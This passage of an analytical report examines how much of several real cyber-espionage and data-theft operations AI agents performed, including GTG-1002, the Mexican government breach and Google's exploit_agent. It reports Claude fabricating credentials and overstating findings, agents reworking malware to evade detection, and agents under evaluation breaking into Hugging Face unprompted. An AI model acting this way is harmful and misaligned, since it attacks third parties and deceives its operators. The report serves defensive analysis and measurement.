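The fan-out formula from earlier gives a range of 7 to 121 intrusions per operator for the first sequence. The lower number is (10 + 60) / 10 and the higher is (2 + 240) / 2. If longer runs needed longer reviews, the range narrows to between 25 and 31.

These figures are upper bounds because the formula includes only the listed minutes of operator work and no time that agents spent waiting. Every minute the operator spent choosing targets, checking credentials or repairing the scaffold lowers the fan-out, so the true number could be below 7. Waiting also lowers it. If each approval request went unanswered for an hour, Cummings and Mitchell's version of the formula would give a fan-out of about 2 to 5.

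Anthropic has a separate estimate of how much labour the AI replaced. Graham said the AI did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, and called the estimate preliminary. A team of ten might work on a single target, so the estimate doesn't show that one operator ran ten intrusions at once. Anthropic has not published how many operators there were or how many intrusions ran at the same time.

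As a rough calculation from the estimate, if the AI did ten people's work and one person did the rest, the AI's share was ten elevenths, or about 91 percent. Klein said the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people, so using one person saved about 90 percent of the labor. Both results are close to the top of Anthropic's range, but neither independently supports it, because Graham used the 80 to 90 percent figure to illustrate the ten-person estimate.

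The table compares the bases, using only what Anthropic has published.

| Base | Available evidence | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | No counts of human and AI actions | Unknown |
| Clock time | Two examples, without scaffold work | 86–99% |
| Expert-equivalent effort | A preliminary estimate of team size | About 90% |
| Phases with no human involvement | At most reconnaissance and documentation | 0–33% |
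| Committing decisions | People took 4 to 6 per campaign, but the AI's decisions are not listed | Unknown |

The phase count depends on how strictly an investigator reads "minimal human intervention", Anthropic's description of reconnaissance, and on whether record-keeping counts as a phase. Most lists leave record-keeping out, and including it adds one phase to the AI's count.

### Invented credentials and failed work

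Anthropic admits that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that runs simulated attacks with AI developers, says this checking slowed the campaign.

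In 2025 Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Later models have completed whole simulated attacks on AISI's ranges without help, so the problem may be much smaller now, but it still affects how to interpret the 2025 figure.

Whether failed AI work should count depends on what the share is for. A measure of activity should include every login attempt, even those that use a useless password, because a defender has to deal with all of them. A measure of labour saved should include only work that an expert would otherwise have had to do. That includes a careful search that correctly finds nothing, since human attackers also spend time on dead ends, but it excludes invented passwords, which save nobody any work and take someone time to identify as false.

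In the invented calculation above, the AI did 40 expert hours of work and people did 5. Suppose 10 of the AI's hours were for steps it only claimed to have completed, and people spent 3 extra hours finding this out. The AI's share then falls from 89 percent to 79 percent (30 of 38 hours). A count of actions would still include the failed work in the AI's share, so Anthropic's reliance on request volumes may have raised its estimate.

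Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 80 to 90 percent covers every attempted intrusion or only the successful ones. If the "handful" of successful intrusions means three to five, the group succeeded against 10 to 17 percent of its targets, and most of the AI's work may have gone into reconnaissance and break-in attempts that failed. Only the successful intrusions could have gone through all six phases, so Anthropic's account of what happened inside networks rests on a few cases. Its most detailed description of data collection covers a single technology company.

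### The critics and the replies

Many security researchers were unconvinced, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called the account "made up". The most common complaint was the lack of evidence. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that Anthropic had published none. An offensive security specialist known as djnn made the same point in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, adding that the company hadn't identified the attackers' tools and that little of the account could be verified. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according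 to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This private sharing answers the charge that the company withheld everything useful, but it doesn't let outsiders check the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does include indicators for some later operations, and Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) reports that security experts largely applauded that document.

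Indicators can help confirm that an intrusion happened and who was behind it, but they would not have settled the 80 to 90 percent figure, because an internet address doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the next machine. Tentler's logs would be much more useful. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* now lists the techniques in a standard format, which djnn had noted was missing, but it follows Anthropic's account closely and doesn't independently confirm the division of labour.

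Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But CyberScoop quotes her as saying that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done, or how often people had to intervene. Beaumont also described the techniques as off-the-shelf and said that defenders could already detect them.

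Anthropic accepts that the tools were ordinary. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques, and Anthropic argues that this makes the campaign more worrying, because other groups could combine the same tools. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the campaign was unimportant, but it doesn't answer Easterly's question about the AI's share. If a scanner takes an hour to examine a network, an expert might need five minutes to start it and read the output. An AI that runs the scanner instead saves five minutes of expert work, not an hour. An estimate of expert-equivalent effort should therefore assume that the expert has the usual tools.

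Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that the AI's false reports of success might explain why so few intrusions worked. There are other possible explanations. Some targets were large technology companies and government agencies, which may have had strong defences. Anthropic also banned accounts as it found them, which may have cut off attacks still in progress. Without a success rate for people attacking the same targets, it is impossible to tell how much the AI's errors mattered.

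Critics also objected to calling the campaign autonomous because people chose the targets and approved the important steps. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram at which a person checked the AI's work or sent it back. Klein largely agreed, saying that the operation still needed a human operator and that Anthropic had not called it "fully automatic or fully agentic". The two sides disagree more about how to describe the campaign than about who did what. In its summary, Anthropic nevertheless calls the campaign the first large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", which many readers would take to mean less human involvement than Klein describes.

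Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He had an interest too, since Meta competed with Anthropic and published open models. Others found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose Claude. Tiffany Saade, a Cisco researcher interviewed by CyberScoop, said she would have expected them to build something private, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. These arguments concern why Anthropic published the account and who the attackers were. Even if they were right, they wouldn't change how much of the work was done by the AI and how much by people.

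Lee and Irregular both accept Anthropic's description and consider the campaign a real change in how attackers use AI. Neither presents separate evidence for the 80 to 90 percent figure, and Irregular works with AI developers. Irregular does point out that an attacker can spread work across several AI providers, so that no single provider could measure the whole operation.

### What Anthropic could and could not see

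Anthropic provides the model, so it could see what the group's accounts sent to Claude, what Claude produced, and when. These records are good evidence of what Claude did. However, Anthropic states that it could see only Claude usage, so the records would not show a person testing a password by hand, discussing a target with colleagues or reading stolen files on another screen unless somebody mentioned it to Claude.

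Unseen human work makes the AI's share look too high. If the attackers also used other AI models without Anthropic seeing it, the share could look too low, because Anthropic may have attributed some of those models' work to people. A large overestimate seems more likely, since Anthropic itself describes substantial human work on the scaffold, but the published evidence doesn't rule out an underestimate.

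The human times in the two examples have a similar weakness, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured them. If it measured from Claude's request for approval to the operator's answer, the times would include any minutes when the operator was away and leave out any preparation the operator did while Claude was still working.

The record may be least complete at the two ends of the operation. People designed and built the scaffold before the first attack. Anthropic says the group appears to have later handed its continuing access to other teams for longer operations, but doesn't describe how those teams worked. If they were mainly people working by hand, the AI's share of the espionage as a whole would be lower than its share of the part that passed through Claude.

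## Comparing figures from later real operations

Since the GTG-1002 campaign, security firms and AI companies have described several more operations in which AI did much of the work. Few of their reports give a percentage, and some instead use phrases such as "nearly all of the work" or "without a human in the loop". To compare these claims, a reader needs to know what each one counts, who could see the work, which phases people carried out themselves, and what they prepared beforehand.

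### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government agencies. The Israeli company Gambit Security outlined the campaign in February and published a technical report in April. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the stolen data included 195 million identities and detailed tax records.

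News accounts of Gambit's findings differ on some basic facts. Live Science reports nine agencies and a small group of attackers. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) also reports at least nine public bodies, but only one attacker. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten agencies and a financial institution. Some agencies denied being breached. If they are right, the operation achieved less than Gambit reports. But the denials are little help in working out how the work was divided, because a person or an AI has to run the commands that fail too.

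Gambit attributed about 75 percent of the remote command execution to AI. It also counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker, 5,317 commands that the AI ran in response, and 34 sessions.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per prompt | 5,317 / 1,088 | 4.9 |
| Prompts per session | 1,088 / 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 / 34 | 156 |
| Prompts per agency, if there were nine | 1,088 / 9 | 121 |

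If the 5,317 commands are the 75 percent that the AI ran, the total was about 7,090, and the attacker ran about 1,770 by hand. Counting each prompt as a human action too would lower the AI's share to 65 percent (5,317 of about 8,180).

Gambit must have counted or estimated the remote commands run without AI, because it gives a percentage of all remote commands. Anthropic had no such figure for GTG-1002 because it could see only what passed through Claude. But Gambit's percentage covers only remote commands. Security Affairs reports that the attackers also used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data, which doesn't require running anything on a victim's machine. The AI may therefore have done much more than 75 percent of the analysis. The percentage also excludes the choice of which agencies to attack.

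People seem to have been much more involved in the Mexico operation than in GTG-1002, although the AI's reported shares of the work are close, at 75 percent in Mexico and 80 to 90 percent in GTG-1002. In GTG-1002, people made four to six decisions per campaign, and the AI could work for hours between them. The attacker in Mexico sent about 121 prompts per agency, 20 to 30 times the number of decisions in a GTG-1002 campaign, and the AI ran about five commands between prompts.

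That ratio is rough because prompts and decisions are different units. Some prompts may only have told the AI to continue, and GTG-1002's operators may have sent messages that Anthropic didn't count as decisions. But even if only one prompt in five contained a choice, the attacker in Mexico would still have made about 24 choices per agency. That attacker was probably planning and correcting throughout, while the people in GTG-1002 mostly approved what the AI proposed.

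If each session was a single run, the first of the average session's 32 prompts started the run and the other 31 were interventions. A test that allowed ten interventions per run would have ended that session about a third of the way through.

Averages can't show the longest stretch the AI worked alone. If 1,000 of the prompts each led to a single command, the other 88 would have led to about 49 each. The attacker would then have supervised most of the work closely and left the AI alone for a few long stretches.

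### Anthropic's September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical. The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The evidence again comes mainly from what the attackers did with Claude, so it may leave out work that people did elsewhere.

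One group, GTG-20006, spied on governments and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The group's AI workflows set up phishing sites, sent the emails, monitored for successful break-ins and organised the stolen data. In the phishing operation, the human operator mainly revised the written instructions, called "skills", that these workflows followed.

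Such revisions to the workflows are hard to count as interventions. If an operator makes them only between runs, a record of interventions would show none, even if the work took all week. If the operator spends 10 hours a week on edits and the workflows run 100 times in that week, the editing averages 6 minutes of human work per run, which a log of any single run would omit.

Besides editing instructions, people in GTG-20006 seem to have directed at least some of the AI's work inside networks. Anthropic describes the AI running commands on victims' systems, collecting passwords and moving through networks "under the actor's direction". A single percentage would hide the difference between this work and the phishing, much of which the group seems to have left to AI.

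The group's agents also tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. People had decided in advance that a detection should trigger a rebuild, so the trigger was ordinary automation. The agents decided what to change, which used to take a skilled developer's time. Measured by expert-equivalent effort, this work could be a large part of the AI's contribution, but a count of committing decisions might leave it out.

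In another case, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into an online software provider. They took the data of about 200 customers, then copied stored login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

"Nearly all" may refer to a much smaller part of an intrusion than "80 to 90 percent" does. Anthropic places the break-in before the data theft, so the phrase may cover only collection and exfiltration. In the invented 50-hour intrusion used earlier, those two phases take 8 expert hours. An AI that did only those phases would have carried out the entire theft but just 16 percent of the intrusion.

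The people in this case may also have needed less skill than those in the Mexican breach. According to Anthropic, operators in these intrusions often gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it work out the details. Very often they may not have understood the systems they were attacking.

A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, divided work between AI and people partly by target. It used AI workflows to target organisations around the world, but its operators did hands-on work only against victims in China. A single autonomy share for the whole group would average two very different arrangements.

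Some of GTG-10007's agents also collected public documents on a schedule while their owners were away. A system that runs for all 168 hours of a week, with somebody working on it for 40 of them, has a clock-time share of 76 percent, and so would a simple download script on the same schedule.

Repeated attacks raise a different problem for measuring expert-equivalent effort. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, found one method that worked and used it against about 30 AI companies in four days, with slight changes for each. An expert who had already attacked 29 companies this way would need little time for the thirtieth. Counting the full hours of a first attempt for every target would greatly exaggerate the labour the AI saved.

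Attackers may also need less preparation now. Building the scaffold was the hardest part of GTG-1002's system, but Anthropic now reports that anyone can download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning that attackers have used another framework, ARTEX, against organisations in several sectors since at least August 2026.

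### ARiES and the 832 banned accounts

Case studies of notable attacks can't show how common these arrangements are. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the summaries to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations.

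They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat posed by the person or group, the model's contribution to the harm they requested, and the observed or potential impact.

Guru and colleagues add these components, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. The difference matters when one component is zero. Suppose an inexperienced user with no harmful intent accidentally produces working attack code, with component scores of 0, 30 and 25. Their product is 0, but their sum is 55, so the case still gets attention. Guru and colleagues accept that an additive score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

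ARiES isn't an autonomy share either, because an account could score highly if a dangerous group used it against important targets, even if a person directed every step. The proportion of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to attackers using AI for more work inside victims' networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

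Sixty-nine percent of the 832 accounts used AI to prepare for attacks by developing capabilities, mainly malware, but only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement. The 6.5 percent is a share of accounts, not the share of lateral movement that AI carried out. Many of these attackers may never have entered a network, and so had no lateral movement to give to AI. If only 108 had entered one, for example, half of them would have used AI to move through it.

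The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which gives extra weight to harmful activities such as lateral movement. The comparison is therefore weak independent evidence that these attackers were more dangerous, though it identifies accounts that used AI during an attack rather than only before it.

### Why counting techniques misses autonomy

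GTG-1002 received the maximum ARiES score of 100 and used 30 ATT&CK techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques used and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7 percent of the variation in risk scores.

A technique describes an act, such as logging in to another machine with a stolen password, but not who picked the machine or typed the command. Suppose one attacker asks a chatbot to explain 30 techniques and carries them all out by hand, while another gives an agent a target and the agent uses the same 30 techniques by itself. The technique count is 30 for both attacks, even though the AI carried out none of the techniques in the first and all of them in the second.

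The count probably also leaves out repeated uses of a technique. The 13,873 observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, which suggests that each technique was usually counted once per account. If so, an agent that broke into 50 machines could add no more to the total than a person who asked for help breaking into one.

An attacker can use a coding agent to write one file or to run an entire intrusion, so the type of software used isn't enough to determine how much of the intrusion the AI carried out. Eighty percent of the attackers used Claude Code, and those who used only the chat interface had similar risk scores to those who used agentic tools.

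Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entries for an AI that links the stages of an attack, changes direction in real time or acts without human intervention. Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE. New entries would help analysts flag such attacks, but an attacker can carry out almost any technique with or without human direction. Recording who chose each existing technique and who executed it would therefore give a more complete picture.

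### Google's September and November reports

Google's analysts rely on different evidence. They and their colleagues at Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, investigate breaches and track attackers, so they can study attacks that use other companies' models. But they may not have the messages that attackers sent to those models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In the September edition, Google found no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

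That edition did describe a theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up AI agents with a prompt, instructions and prepared playbooks. The playbooks directed the scanning and collection, and the system handled technical problems without an operator. People had therefore made many of the decisions in advance. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation within the six hours, so at least some of the preparation was quick, although somebody may have written the playbooks earlier.

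Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), also from September, describes the model in some newer attacks as "a participant rather than an advisor". That description fits the credential theft, but a model that participates in an attack may still follow a plan that someone else wrote.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an attack framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The framework monitors updates to popular web software, looks for the flaw that each update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google's analysts believe the framework carried out the first attack without a human in the loop at any stage.

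Another attack had been described in a similar way a year earlier. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that Anthropic had found the first documented "fully automated cyberattack", but in that attack, GTG-1002, people had chosen the targets and approved the main steps.

Google's claim, as Otto quotes it, is narrower than his summary. Google says the attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysts placed the current threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both descriptions would fit an operator who only starts the system, but "Stage 5" doesn't support a claim that nobody was involved at all.

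The next table sets out the evidence for each part of the operation.

| Part of the operation | Published evidence | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and configuring the system | A configuration file with instructions for its user | At least partly a person |
| Choosing targets | Victim data pointing to French media, entertainment and education websites | Unclear |
| Finding flaws, writing exploits and launching them | A framework that does all three automatically | AI, in an order fixed beforehand |
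| Working inside victims' systems | Scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access | Unclear |
| Taking data | Stolen data on the same server | Unclear |

The stolen data shows that at least one theft succeeded, but it doesn't show that the AI carried it out alone. A person could have run the scripts after the AI gained access. Of the six phases listed earlier, the evidence clearly supports AI control of one, initial access, and perhaps a second, reconnaissance, or 17 to 33 percent of the phases. The true share could be higher, because the published evidence doesn't show who handled the others.

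It is also unclear how often the system succeeded. According to Otto, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, but most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Counting every exploit that exploit_agent wrote could therefore greatly overstate what it achieved.

Other attackers were using AI for smaller parts of their operations. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes public frameworks that automated individual steps of live intrusions, including one against the US aerospace sector. The November report is evidence that unattended exploitation is possible in a real operation, but not that most attackers now work this way.

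### What "no human" means when people built the system

Riley reports that the configuration file for exploit_agent contained an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". An AI assistant could have written the file for the person it was helping, so AI may also have helped build the system. But a person still had to obtain the keys and start the system. Markovic adds that a comment in the file called the system a "pilot", which suggests that its operators were still trying it out.

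"No human in the loop" can reasonably mean that nobody intervened between the release of an update and the attack on a website. This matters to defenders because the attack doesn't have to wait for a person to notice the update or approve the exploit. Unlike a worm, exploit_agent also had to work out a new flaw and write code for it, so its AI models made choices nobody had specified in advance.

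The phrase could also mean that no person chose the victims, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the operator told the system to look for French media websites, a person made one decision that covered many targets, and the record should state the instruction and the number of targets.

Someone configured exploit_agent, so the "no human" claim is false if it means that people did no work. It is fair to say that AI found and exploited flaws unattended, using a system that people had set up, though the system's later phases remain uncertain.

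In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human attacker involved. Otto notes that the agents did not appear to be aiming at specific targets, so the incident also differs from an operation in which a person chooses a victim and leaves the attack to AI.

### The operations side by side

The six operations in the table can't be ranked by autonomy because the claims about them measure different things and cover different parts of an intrusion.

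| Operation | What the figure or claim counts | Who could see the work | What people kept | What people prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of "tactical work", which Anthropic doesn't define | Anthropic, through Claude usage | Choice of targets and other main decisions, 4–6 per campaign | A custom scaffold |
| Mexican agencies | About 75% of remote command execution | Gambit, an outside security firm | Frequent direction and about a quarter of the commands | Hours of preparation unknown |
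| GTG-20006 | No percentage; in the phishing operation, the operator mainly revised instructions | Anthropic, mainly through Claude usage | Revisions and direction of some work inside networks | Workflows, skills and a malware toolkit |
| ShinyHunters data theft | "Nearly all" of the work, perhaps only after the break-in | Anthropic, mainly through Claude usage | General goals and possibly the break-in | Existing access to the software company |
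| Credential theft in Google's September report | No percentage; thousands of credentials in under six hours | Mandiant, through its investigation | Apparently the break-in | Playbooks and agent instructions |
| exploit_agent | No human involvement in finding and exploiting flaws | Google, through an exposed server | Configuration; role in target choice and later phases unclear | The framework and additional scripts |
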